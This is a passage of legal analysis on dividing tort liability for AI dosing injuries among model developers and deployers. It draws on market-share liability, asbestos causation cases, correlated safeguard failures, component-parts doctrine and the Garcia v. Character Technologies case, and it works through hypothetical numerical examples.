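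A New Jersey appeals judge, William Dreier, came close to adopting this idea in the vaccine case *Shackil*. Each manufacturer kept records of brain injuries after vaccination, and Eli Lilly said it could show that its vaccine was markedly safer. Dreier would have started with market shares and lowered the share of any company that proved a lower injury rate. Neither of the other judges on the panel endorsed his theory, and the state's highest court later rejected the family's claim.

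There is more evidence on guns. The federal agency that traces guns for police traced more than 240,000 in the 2002 fiscal year. Rifles and shotguns made up more than half of all sales but less than a quarter of the traced guns, so sales alone would greatly overstate their role in crime. Boston asked a court to divide its losses from untraced guns among gun companies according to each company's share of traced guns. The judge refused, noting that no earlier court had defined market share that way.

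The American Law Institute's draft on the subject described adjusting for risk as attractive in theory but impractical, because even plain market shares are expensive to work out. This objection is serious, since the parties in the California DES cases spent years arguing over the shares. Rostron replies that refusing to divide the loss also produces errors, all of which fall on the victims. In the dosing example, plain shares would charge A and C $9 million too much and B and D $9 million too little. Refusing to divide the loss would leave the patients with the whole $40 million.

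Rostron would still require proof that every company in the group was at fault. A California court refused to divide the loss among makers of polio vaccine because the plaintiff claimed that only one of them had made a bad batch. Similarly, a patient could not use the rule if only D's model had the dosing flaw.

But suppose that all four models have the flaw and only C took proper care. Rostron notes that courts would normally dismiss the claim against all four, because the one innocent company might have caused the injury. That result makes sense if each defendant might have to pay the whole loss. It is harder to justify when each pays only its own share, because the court could leave C's share unpaid. With risk-weighted shares, the patients would then recover $35 million and go without C's $5 million.

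### Choosing the market

To divide the loss among AI developers, a court would first have to decide which uses of their models to count. The market should include only uses for the task that caused the injury. For dosing injuries, the court should count only queries about drug doses, because a developer might have most of the country's chatbot users but almost none of its clinics.

The relevant period is easier to establish for AI than for paint. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a lead paint claim partly because an expert could date the two layers of lead paint only to 1933–1939 and 1955–1969, and the companies' market shares had changed over those years. A clinic's records usually give the day and even the hour of an injection. The date matters because developers replace their models often, and a court should not charge A for its old model's failures at its new model's failure rate.

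In *George v. Parke-Davis*, Washington's highest court said that if the mother's dosage and type of pill were known, the trial court should count only sales of that kind of pill. If a clinic's records show that it used a small, cheap model but not which company made it, a court could likewise count only small, cheap models.

Narrower markets fit each patient better but leave less evidence for each calculation. If a court calculated separate shares for every state and every month of one year, it would have 600 markets, and the 600 traced injuries in the dosing example would average one per market. National shares for each quarter would probably be more reliable, unless there was good evidence that clinics in one region used different models from those used elsewhere.

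### Choosing the unit

The Washington judges also let trial courts choose among milligrams, revenue and other reliable measures when nobody knew which pills the mother had taken. For AI, the obvious candidates are queries, tokens, users and revenue. The choice can greatly change each developer's share, because models produce different amounts of text, models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and developers charge different prices.

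Suppose that the four developers' models use different numbers of tokens to answer a dosing question and that clinics pay different prices for them.

| Developer | Tokens per query | Price per million tokens | Share of queries | Share of tokens | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | $12 | 40% | 20% | 48% |
| B | 2,000 | $6 | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| C | 1,000 | $4 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
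| D | 8,000 | $1 | 10% | 40% | 8% |

If the court divided the $40 million by queries, D would pay $4 million. D would pay $16 million if the court used tokens, because D's model reasons at length before it answers, and $3.2 million if the court used revenue, because D charges so little. Each developer's lawyers would probably favour whichever unit cost their client least.

Queries are the best of these units for dosing because each one is a separate chance to injure a patient. An answer's risk does not grow in proportion to its length or increase with its price. Counting users would give a nurse who asks one question a month the same weight as one who asks fifty a day. Some products send a model a dozen requests before recommending one dose, so the court should count finished recommendations instead of every request.

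Once the court adjusts for risk, it gets the same shares whether it counts queries or tokens, provided it measures failure rates in the unit it counts. D's model fails four times as often per query as A's but uses eight times as many tokens per query, so it fails half as often per token. B's and C's models fail as often per token as A's. Multiplying each developer's share of tokens by its model's failure rate per token, relative to A's, gives 20 for A, 30 for B, 10 for C and 20 for D. D's share of the risk is therefore 20 out of 80, or 25 percent, the same as the court would get by counting queries.

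### Counting open-weight copies and derived models

A developer that publishes open weights cannot count the queries, because other companies run the copies. Download figures are a poor substitute, since one download might serve a thousand clinics and another might never be used. Revenue is an even worse substitute, because D would pay nothing if it gave its model away, even though the model handled a tenth of the queries.

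The court could instead appoint an expert to ask a random sample of clinics which models they used. If the sample had 400 clinics of similar size, an estimate that D had 10 percent of the market would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or $1.2 million of the $40 million loss. Clinics that kept no records would be a problem, particularly if they were also the most likely to run their own copies.

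The court must also decide whose share includes a modified copy. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes D's model and sells the result under a new name. The court should count each query to the new model once, either for D or for the firm. If D's original model and the firm's version make the same mistakes on the same test questions, the flaw probably came from D, and the queries belong in D's share.

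If the original gives a dangerous dose in 4 of every 10,000 answers, and the modified version gives one in the same 4 plus 2 others, D's training accounts for two-thirds of the modified version's risk and the firm's changes for the rest. If the two versions fail on entirely different questions, the firm more likely caused the flaw. The comparison requires a copy of the modified version, which the firm may have deleted.

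If another company trains a model on answers from A's models, queries to that model should normally count towards the other company's share rather than A's, because the other company released it and could have tested it.

### Weighting the shares by risk

A developer's risk-weighted share is *sr* / Σ*sr*, where *s* is its share of queries, *r* is its model's failure rate and Σ*sr* is the sum of *sr* across all developers. Only the relative rates matter, because doubling every rate would leave the shares unchanged.

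| Developer | Share of queries | Relative failure rate | Share × rate | Risk-weighted share | Pays under plain shares | Pays under risk-weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 40 | 25% | $16 million | $10 million |
| B | 30% | 2 | 60 | 37.5% | $12 million | $15 million |
| C | 20% | 1 | 20 | 12.5% | $8 million | $5 million |
| D | 10% | 4 | 40 | 25% | $4 million | $10 million |

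The patients receive $40 million either way, but plain shares make A pay four times as much as D even though their models injured the same number of people. The adjustment corrects this by moving $6 million from A's bill to D's and $3 million from C's to B's.

An expert could estimate the failure rates by putting the same dosing questions to the versions of the models that clinics were using and having doctors or pharmacists check the answers. The test would have to be large, because dangerous answers may be rare. If A's model gives one dangerous dose in every 10,000 answers, a test of 10,000 questions would have a 37 percent chance of finding none, and A would then appear to owe nothing. A million questions would produce about 100 failures for A and 400 for D. An expert could ask that many questions, but checking all the answers by hand would be impractical, so most of the checking would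 have to be automatic.

Tests can also mislead because people use a product differently in practice. Rostron gives the example of cigarettes, whose tar and nicotine the US government measured with a smoking machine. People who switched to "low tar" brands smoked them more intensely, so the real differences in risk were much smaller than the machine's results implied. Clinics and software firms may also compensate for a model's faults. A firm that knows D's model is unreliable might block any dose above a safe limit, so the model would injure fewer patients than its test results suggest. The expert should therefore test the finished product where possible, using questions that resemble the clinic's real cases.

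### Using the traced injuries as weights

Investigators could get the weights from the 600 traced injuries without any of this testing. If they were equally likely to trace an injury whichever model caused it, they would expect to trace 150 to A, 225 to B, 75 to C and 150 to D. These counts are 25, 37.5, 12.5 and 25 percent of the total, the same as the risk-weighted shares. The counts already reflect how often clinics used each model, how often it failed and how well the clinics caught its mistakes.

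Six hundred injuries are enough for a reasonable estimate. D's 25 percent share would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, or $1.4 million. With only 20 traced injuries, the margin would be about 19 points, and the court would do better to rely on tests.

The greater danger is that some injuries are easier to trace than others. Critics of the gun data argued that police were more likely to trace unusual or controversial weapons. Rostron answered that fifty large cities had begun requesting traces of every crime gun they recovered, which largely removed police discretion over which guns to trace. A similar proposal for space would charge countries for damage by untraceable debris according to their share of the larger pieces that radar can track. But explosions may produce small pieces without many large ones, so a country's share of the large pieces could be a poor guide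 to how much untraceable debris it produced.

For AI, the most likely source of bias is the difference between closed services and open-weight models. Suppose D publishes its model's weights and many clinics run their own copies without logs. Investigators might then trace 72 percent of the injuries caused by the other three models, whose developers keep server records, but only 24 percent of those caused by D's model.

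| Developer | All injuries | Traced | Share of traced injuries | Untraced | Pays for untraced injuries | Untraced harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 180 | 30% | 70 | $12 million | $7 million |
| B | 375 | 270 | 45% | 105 | $18 million | $10.5 million |
| C | 125 | 90 | 15% | 35 | $6 million | $3.5 million |
| D | 250 | 60 | 10% | 190 | $4 million | $19 million |

D caused nearly half of the untraced injuries but would pay for a tenth of them. D would pay a smaller share as more of the injuries it caused went untraced, so the developer whose model leaves the fewest records would benefit most.

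Even the correct risk-weighted shares would divide the untraced loss wrongly, because they describe all 1,000 injuries and not just the 400 that remain untraced. They would charge D 25 percent of that loss, or $10 million. The court should instead use the shares to estimate how many injuries each developer's model caused, then subtract those already traced to it. D's model caused about 250 injuries, and D has paid for 60 of them, so it should pay for the other 190.

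A court that knew the tracing rates could reach the same figure from the traced injuries alone, since 60 divided by 0.24 is also 250. But the tracing rate for open-weight models is hard to determine because the records are missing. It is safer to calculate the shares separately from tests and from traced injuries, then compare them. If the tests suggest that D caused 25 percent of the injuries but only 10 percent of the traced ones are D's, either the tests are wrong or D's injuries are harder to trace. The court should find out which before it orders anyone to pay.

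## Asbestos and injuries with several contributing causes

Market-share liability divides a loss among companies when only one of them can have caused it. Most asbestos workers had a different problem. A worker might breathe dust from a dozen companies' products over a career and remember several of the brands, but nobody could say how much each company's dust had contributed to the disease.

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and manufacturers put it in pipe insulation, gaskets, cement and other building materials. Breathing the fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs). These diseases usually take decades to appear.

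Asbestosis builds up, so each substantial exposure makes it worse. Cancer is harder to attribute. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court described two theories of how asbestos causes it. In the first, repeated scarring leads to a tumour, so every significant exposure is a cause. In the second, a single fibre or group of fibres starts the tumour, so only the company that supplied those fibres caused the cancer, and nobody can find out which company that was. The judges compared such a worker to Charles Summers, who could not tell which hunter's pellet had hit his eye.

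### How much exposure is enough

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years and developed both asbestosis and mesothelioma. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a federal appeals court held several insulation makers strictly liable. They had not tested their products and had ignored medical knowledge public for more than 30 years. The companies objected that Borel could not show whose insulation had made him ill. The court answered that asbestosis is cumulative, so a jury could find that each company had caused some of the harm. Since nobody could divide the harm among them, each was liable for all of it.

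Lawyers then began to sue every company whose asbestos might have been at a workplace, and courts had to decide how much contact with a product was enough. In *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning Corp.* (1986), a pipefitter who had worked at a Baltimore shipyard from 1940 to 1979 sued 19 companies. His lawyers argued that he should reach a jury against any company whose asbestos was at the shipyard while he was. The appeals court instead required a plaintiff to show exposure to a particular product "on a regular basis over some extended period of time", close to where he actually worked. Lawyers call this the frequency, regularity and proximity test, and the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania notes that many courts have accepted it.

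A worker can fail the test even if he was certainly exposed to someone's asbestos. Charles Connor, whose exposure was at issue in *Darrell Connor v. Covil Corporation* (2021), spent 18 years at a railway, where he regularly had to blow asbestos dust off his clothes with compressed air. He then managed training at a polyester factory from an asbestos-free office about 200 feet from the main plant. He died of mesothelioma at 90. His son sued 22 defendants, including Covil, which had supplied the insulation on the factory's pipes. Connor sometimes walked through the plant and often saw the contractor's workers who maintained the insulation. But no witness remembered seeing him near them while they were handling it, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the claim against Covil should not go to trial.

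### Contributing to the risk in California

Charles Rutherford, a sheet metal worker, spent 40 years at a naval shipyard in California and died of lung cancer in 1988. A colleague compared the asbestos dust in the ships' engine rooms to a Texas dust storm. Rutherford had also smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for at least 30 years. His family's claim named 19 companies, and nearly all of them settled before the second stage of the trial. The main company left was Owens-Illinois, which had made an insulation called Kaylo from 1948 to 1958.

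Under the local court's standing rule for asbestos cases, once the family proved that Kaylo was defective, that Rutherford had breathed its fibres and that asbestos had caused his cancer, Owens-Illinois had to prove that Kaylo was not a cause. The California Supreme Court rejected this rule because it thought asbestos plaintiffs could manage without it. They need only show, to a reasonable medical probability, that the defendant's product was a substantial factor in the total dose the worker inhaled, and therefore in the risk of cancer. A factor is substantial if it is more than negligible or theoretical. Plaintiffs do not have to trace the fibre that started the cancer.

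The plaintiff therefore still bears the burden of proof but has much less to prove. If the single-fibre theory is right, Owens-Illinois may have paid for a cancer that another company's fibre started. But the company had conceded that plaintiffs could not be expected to trace fibres, and it is hard to see how they could have won under any other rule. Ramakrishnan considers asbestos by far the most important example in practice of courts relaxing proof of causation, ahead of the better-known DES cases.

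The jury assigned 1.2 percent of the fault to Owens-Illinois, 2.5 percent to Rutherford for smoking, and the rest to other asbestos makers and his employers. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as grief, but can be made to pay all of the economic losses. After deductions for the settlements, Owens-Illinois owed $2,160 for noneconomic losses and $177,047 for economic losses. Its 1.2 percent share of the $278,510 in economic losses would have been about $3,300, so under joint liability it owed more than fifty times its share.

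### Doubling the risk in Texas

Timothy Bostic learned that he had mesothelioma at 40 and died the next year. From the age of five, he had helped his father mix and sand joint compound, which builders use to smooth the seams between sheets of plasterboard. His father said they nearly always used Georgia-Pacific's brand. Bostic had also cut asbestos cloth at a glass factory during three summers. His family sued 40 companies, and a jury blamed Georgia-Pacific for 75 percent of the harm and the glass company for 25 percent. The trial court awarded the family about $11.6 million, including punitive damages. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014) that the family should receive nothing from Georgia-Pacific.

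The family's experts testified that every exposure above the normal background level contributed to the disease. The judges replied that everyone has some asbestos in their lungs, and that this theory would make a company liable whenever a patient had been exposed to its product. They required the family to estimate how much asbestos Bostic had inhaled from Georgia-Pacific's compound. Without direct proof of causation, the family also had to show that this dose had more than doubled his risk of mesothelioma.

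The Texas Supreme Court did not require the family to prove that Bostic would have stayed healthy without the compound, as a lower court apparently had. It thought this requirement unreasonable when a worker had breathed asbestos from many sources. But showing that a product doubled the risk will not always be enough. If a company's product doubled the risk and another source multiplied it by 10,000, a jury could find that the company's product was not a substantial factor.

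The doubling rule has a serious weakness when many companies each add a modest amount of risk. Suppose a worker's background risk of a disease is 1 in 10,000 and five careless companies each add 0.8 in 10,000. Together, the companies account for 80 percent of the total risk of 5 in 10,000. But none has doubled the background risk, so the worker could lose against all five. A California jury could hold all five liable. The Texas judges suggested that a plaintiff might not have to satisfy the doubling rule after proving that only the defendants' products could have caused the disease, but few workers could exclude every other source.

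### Why courts did not divide the loss by sales

In 1987, the Supreme Court of Ohio refused to apply either the hunters' rule or market-share liability to asbestos, pointing out that more than 165 companies had supplied asbestos products. The largest, Johns-Manville, had gone through bankruptcy, and nobody could sue it. In a 1989 mesothelioma case, the Texas Supreme Court rejected market-share liability and every other theory of collective liability because it thought a plaintiff must prove who supplied the harmful product.

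The products also varied far more than DES did. Manufacturers used six kinds of asbestos mineral, and some were more dangerous than others. The Supreme Court of Florida explained in 1985 that the danger also depended on how much asbestos a product contained and how easily its fibres escaped into the air. A loosely packed insulating blanket can give off far more dust than a solid block. A company's sales were therefore a poor measure of how much harm it had done. Brake pads became one of the few exceptions because they were fairly uniform.

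Even accurate adjustments for danger would not have solved the problem, because workers had been exposed to different products. Suppose two companies each sold half of the country's insulation, and a worker spent 30 years at a shipyard that bought from only one of them. Under national market shares, the other company would pay for half of an injury it could not have caused. Asbestos workers could often describe the products they had used and call their colleagues as witnesses, whereas DES daughters could seldom work out what their mothers had bought. Courts saw little reason to replace the workers' evidence with a national average, and the Rutherford family did not ask for market shares.

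Market shares might still have helped workers who could name none of the makers. Most states left them without a claim.

### The British cases and the Compensation Act

British claimants usually sued their employers instead of the manufacturers. In December 2001 the Court of Appeal ruled that a mesothelioma victim whom several employers had carelessly exposed to asbestos could recover nothing, because the victim could not prove whose dust had caused the disease. Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, attacked the ruling in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services and five related appeals* and noted that most victims had been in this position.

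The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the decision in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). A single fibre was as likely as many fibres to have triggered a worker's mesothelioma, so no claimant could satisfy the but-for test. The judges held that an employer was liable if its carelessness had materially increased the worker's risk of the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might then pay for a disease it had not caused, but he thought leaving the victim with nothing would be a much greater injustice.

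*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), a worker had breathed asbestos while working for a company that later became insolvent, for Corus's predecessor, and for himself. The House of Lords held that Corus was liable, but only in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if a company is liable for creating a risk, it should pay according to the size of that risk. The New York court reasoned similarly about DES. Lord Rodger dissented because the worker would bear the shares of insolvent employers.

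Parliament agreed with him within three months. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases, and lets an employer that pays recover contributions from the others.

Suppose a worker with mesothelioma has lost £200,000. The worker was not careless, and spent ten years with careless employer A, five with careless employer B and five self-employed, all in equally dusty conditions.

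| Rule | Worker receives if A and B can pay | Worker receives if B is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | £0 | £0 |
| *Barker* | £150,000 | £100,000 |
| Compensation Act 2006 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

A is not liable under the ordinary rule, because the chance that its dust caused the disease is exactly one half, but under the Act it may have to pay £200,000, including the share for the risk that arose while the worker was self-employed.

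In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held a factory's owner liable for the full loss even though the factory had raised an office worker's risk of mesothelioma by only 18 percent above the background level. In Texas, the family would have needed evidence that the factory had more than doubled the risk.

British judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow. It applies because science cannot identify the source of the disease, so it would not help a claimant who had merely lost the relevant records. The Act covers only mesothelioma, so courts still apportion liability by risk for other diseases to which *Fairchild* applies, such as lung cancer.

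### What the litigation cost

Carroll and colleagues (2005) estimated in the RAND Corporation's *Asbestos Litigation* that about 730,000 people had made asbestos claims in the United States by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other defendants. The defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on these claims. About $21 billion went to their own legal costs, and another $19 billion went to the claimants' lawyers and other expenses. Claimants kept about $30 billion, or 42 cents of every dollar.

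That comes to roughly $41,000 per claimant, but the cases differed widely. Most claimants did not have cancer, and some had no noticeable symptoms. The legal costs are more worrying for anyone planning to handle AI injuries the same way. If only 42 percent of the money reached the victims, the companies would have to spend about $95 million to deliver $40 million to the 400 untraced patients in the dosing example.

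Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and by 2011 about 100 companies had done the same, at least partly because of asbestos. Many of them set up trusts. The company puts money or shares into the trust, and the bankruptcy court sends all present and future asbestos claims there, so that the company can keep operating without being sued over those claims. A claimant gives the trust medical records and evidence of exposure, which is usually easier than proving a case at trial. The trust then pays a fixed percentage of a standard value for the disease, to leave money for people who have not yet fallen ill.

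According to a 2011 report by the US Government Accountability Office, 60 asbestos trusts held about $37 billion. Between 1988 and 2010, they paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, an average of about $5,300 per claim. One person could claim from many trusts, so the number of claims is much larger than the number of victims. The median trust paid 25 percent of a claim's standard value.

### Solvent companies with small roles

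As the main insulation makers went bankrupt, lawyers turned to companies whose products had given off less dust. By the late 1990s, companies outside the traditional asbestos industry accounted for more than half of the spending on claims. Lasker and Faulk (2014), in *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Any Exposure Causation in Asbestos Litigation*, welcomed the Texas decisions for limiting claims against these "non-bankrupt secondary" defendants. *The Any Exposure Theory Round II* criticises plaintiffs' lawyers for pursuing claims over ever smaller exposures, including those of relatives who breathed dust from a worker's clothes. Defence lawyers wrote both articles, but there is some support for this criticism. In one case before the California Court of Appeal (2015), a jury had assigned two asbestos suppliers only 5 and 3 percent of the fault.

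The best evidence for the critics comes from the bankruptcy of Garlock Sealing Technologies, which made gaskets to seal pipe joints. The gaskets held their asbestos fibres fairly tightly, and workers often handled them alongside much dustier insulation made by companies that no longer existed. Garlock filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The claimants' representatives, relying largely on Garlock's past settlements, estimated that it owed $1 billion to $1.3 billion for present and future mesothelioma claims. In January 2014 Judge George Hodges put the figure at $125 million.

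Hodges thought Garlock's past settlements were inflated because the company had often paid to avoid the expense of a trial, and because some claimants' lawyers had withheld evidence that their clients had breathed other companies' asbestos. He let Garlock investigate 15 settled cases in detail and found that lawyers had withheld evidence in every one. On average, these claimants had disclosed exposure to about two bankrupt companies' products while suing Garlock, then made claims against the trusts of about 19 such companies.

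Garlock had settled thousands of cases, so these fifteen do not show how common the practice was. Under the plan that ended its bankruptcy in 2017, Garlock and related companies agreed to put $480 million into a trust, rather than $125 million.

More than a dozen states now require plaintiffs to disclose their trust claims, which gives juries a fuller picture of who was responsible. But disclosure does not help a victim when the main wrongdoers cannot pay. Suppose a victim has lost $1 million, bankrupt companies were responsible for 90 percent of the harm, and their trusts pay a quarter of what they owe, or $225,000. A solvent company was responsible for the other 10 percent. If it owes only its own share, it pays $100,000 and the victim is left $675,000 short. If it is jointly liable, it pays the remaining $775,000.

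Neither result is attractive. Defenders of broad liability reply that a careless company, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the shortfall, and that many victims would otherwise have had no worthwhile claim. This argument is good where the company's product added to the danger, but much weaker where the exposure was so slight that the company probably made no difference. The California court's loose definition of a substantial factor is therefore easier to defend in a state where each company pays only its own share.

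### What asbestos law offers the untraced patients

Asbestos law relaxes the requirement to prove which exposure caused a disease, but a worker must still prove exposure to the defendant's product. Most of the 400 untraced patients could not show that their clinic had ever used A's model, so their claims against A would fail for much the same reason as the claim against Covil.

A patient has a stronger argument if the clinic regularly sent its queries to either A's model or B's at random. Both models then contributed to the danger of being treated there, and the patient could cite *Rutherford*. But Rutherford breathed dust from many products, whereas this patient received one dose from one model. Science also could not establish the missing facts in *Rutherford* and *Fairchild*, while a simple log would have identified the model. A court might well refuse to extend the rule to a gap in the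 evidence that better record-keeping would have prevented.

The closest parallel to asbestos would be a drug that gradually damages the kidneys. Suppose a patient receives 40 slightly excessive doses over a year, and the clinic's log shows that A's model set 30 of them and B's model set 10. Nobody can tell which dose pushed the kidneys into failure. Under *Rutherford*, both developers could be liable if they were careless, and a jury could reasonably assign three-quarters of the responsibility to A.

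### Two safeguards that miss the same overdose

Some injuries with several causes need no special rule. Suppose a doctor types 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The clinic's AI assistant should warn the doctor, and the pharmacy's checking software should warn the pharmacist, but neither does. If either system had warned anyone, the dose would have been corrected. Each failure therefore passes the but-for test, and so does the doctor's mistake.

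A careless supplier therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the other system should have caught the error. It could argue instead that the doctor would have ignored the warning. That argument will sometimes be plausible, because doctors dismiss many warnings from prescribing software.

The number of patients injured depends heavily on whether the two systems tend to miss the same overdoses. Suppose each misses 5 percent of overdoses. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If they always fail on the same prescriptions, both miss 5 percent, and the pharmacy's check catches no additional overdoses. In general, the chance that both miss an overdose is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that each misses it and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures.

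| Correlation | Both systems miss | Overdoses missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | about 263 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

A patient might therefore blame the pharmacy for buying a checker built on the same model as the clinic's assistant. To win, the patient would have to show that the pharmacy had a duty to choose a different model and that a different model would probably have caught the overdose. No court seems to have decided whether pharmacies have such a duty.

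This second point also depends on the correlation. An independent checker would catch 95 percent of the overdoses that the assistant missed. With a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only 47.5 percent of them, and the patient would narrowly fail to prove causation. The patient could prove it only if the correlation were below about 0.47. The pharmacy's lawyers would therefore want to cite evidence, such as the 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues, that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

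If both products use A's model, the patient has a simpler claim against A, because one flaw disabled both safeguards and correcting it would have restored both.

### Two systems that each recommend the wrong dose

The but-for test breaks down when either of two errors would have caused the injury on its own. Suppose a clinic consults both developer A's model and developer B's, and the nurse is willing to act on either one's advice. Both models recommend 50 mg instead of 5 mg. If A's model had given the right dose, the nurse would still have followed B's, and vice versa. Each developer can say that its own error made no difference, so under the but-for test the patient's claims against both fail.

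Law teachers usually illustrate this with two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. The American Law Institute's rule on multiple sufficient causes, which the Texas judges discuss in *Bostic*, treats each act as a factual cause if it would have been one without the other. The patient can then hold both developers liable if both were careless.

How the clinic uses the advice determines whether the patient needs this rule. If the nurse gives a dose only when both models recommend it, each error is an ordinary but-for cause, because a correct answer from either model would have prevented the injection. The developers' conduct is the same whichever procedure the clinic uses, so it would be odd if the procedure decided whether they were liable, and the rule on multiple sufficient causes avoids that result.

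Some products ask three models the same question and follow the majority. If all three wrongly recommend 50 mg, no single error was necessary for the harm, because the other two would still have formed a majority, and no single error was enough to cause it. The Institute's commentary also covers this situation. Under it, an act can count as a cause even if it produced the harm only in combination with others, as when a person receives more than enough of a poison from several sources. A separate rule excuses a defendant whose contribution was trivial, but it would probably not cover one vote in three.

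The patient may have a claim even if only A was careless. The Institute's older rule lets a jury treat a negligent act as a cause even if an innocent one would have done the same damage alone. Alternative liability covers cases where the patient does not know which of the two caused the harm, and a claim under it would have failed because B was careful. Here, the patient can prove that A's model gave the wrong advice and that the nurse had received it.

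A developer could argue that, without its model, the clinic would have bought another with the same flaw. Neither rule defeats this argument, because the other model gave no advice about this patient and so was not a second cause of the injection.

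## Dividing the loss between model developers and deployers

The 600 traced patients in the dosing example can name the developer, but its model reached them inside a software firm's product, and a clinic nurse acted on the model's advice. A court must still decide which of these businesses are liable and how much of the loss each should bear.

### Suppliers of parts

Products liability reaches every company in the supply chain (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*), so the patient need not work out which one made the mistake. But many states now protect a seller that merely passed the product on, unless the manufacturer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Courts usually regard a clinic as providing a service instead of selling a product, so the patient would have to prove that the clinic was careless, for example because the nurse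 ignored a dose that was obviously ten times too high.

The software firm made the finished product, and the developer supplied a part of it. American courts judge such suppliers under the component-parts doctrine, which the American Law Institute set out in its 1998 Restatement on products liability. A supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

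Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and a patient weighs 70 kilograms, or about 154 pounds. If developer B's model receives the right weight and still recommends 154 mg, the model is defective. But the software firm's code might send the number 154 with no unit, and the model might treat it as kilograms. The firm's design would then have caused the overdose, and B would be liable only if its engineers had helped to build the connection. The patient could argue that a well-designed model would have prompted for the unit, so even this simple mistake is not clearly one company's fault.

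The doctrine matters most when the maker of the finished product cannot pay. In the 1980s Vitek, a small Texas company, made jaw implants from Teflon it bought from DuPont. The implants broke apart in patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996. Teflon was safe for many other uses, and DuPont had warned Vitek that it did not make the material for medical implants. Two years later Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of implant materials, because it feared the suppliers would stop selling them.

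B could argue that its model is like Teflon, a general material with thousands of uses. The comparison is weak in some respects because B can test its model on dosing questions before release, monitor its use through the API and correct it after release. DuPont could do little about Teflon once Vitek had bought it. B's argument would be weaker still if B had advertised the model to clinics.

Botero Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, draws on these rules for components and raw materials to decide when each company behind an AI system should be liable. Courts should consider:

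- the relative expertise of the companies involved
- the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient
- the setting in which the system is used
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the use and its risks
- how far each company took part in what caused the harm

In the dosing example, B knows most about the model, while the software firm knows most about clinics. B can correct the model's error about a drug for all customers at once, so it is probably cheapest for B to do it. The firm is better placed to block doses above a safe limit, because it knows which drugs its clinics use. If B's terms forbade medical use but B could see that clinics were sending it dosing questions, B could hardly claim that the use was unforeseeable.

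These factors seem more useful than asking whether a model is a "component", since they identify what each company could have done. But they can conflict, which makes the result hard to predict before trial. In a separate report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila proposes that companies along the chain share liability when a claimant can show they were at fault. The proposal would also make it easier for claimants to get evidence and prove their case, and keep stricter liability for some situations.

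### Google and the Character.AI app

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the leading American case on the liability of a supplier behind an AI product. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. The founders had worked on a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. After Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, they left to start Character Technologies.

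The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the court rejected Character Technologies' argument that its app was software rather than a tangible product. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations.

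Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway agreed that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. Google had also provided specialised chips and cloud services, without which, Garcia said, the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway held that this was enough for the component claim to proceed. She contrasted it with an earlier case, in which a company's work designing seats with a carmaker did not amount to substantial participation in designing the car.

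Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's employees had researched the dangers of such chatbots, and Conway thought one could infer from this that Google knew the app was defective. In 2023 the Supreme Court had decided that Twitter was not liable for a terrorist group's use of its ordinary public service, but Conway considered Google's situation different because it had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies.

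A developer that sells the same API to thousands of customers looks more like Twitter on this second claim, unless it gives one customer special help. The component claim would be easier to bring against such a developer than it was against Google, since nobody would dispute who supplied the model. Conway's distinction should also protect a developer that only publishes research that others imitate, but probably not one that publishes a model's weights, because the weights are the component.

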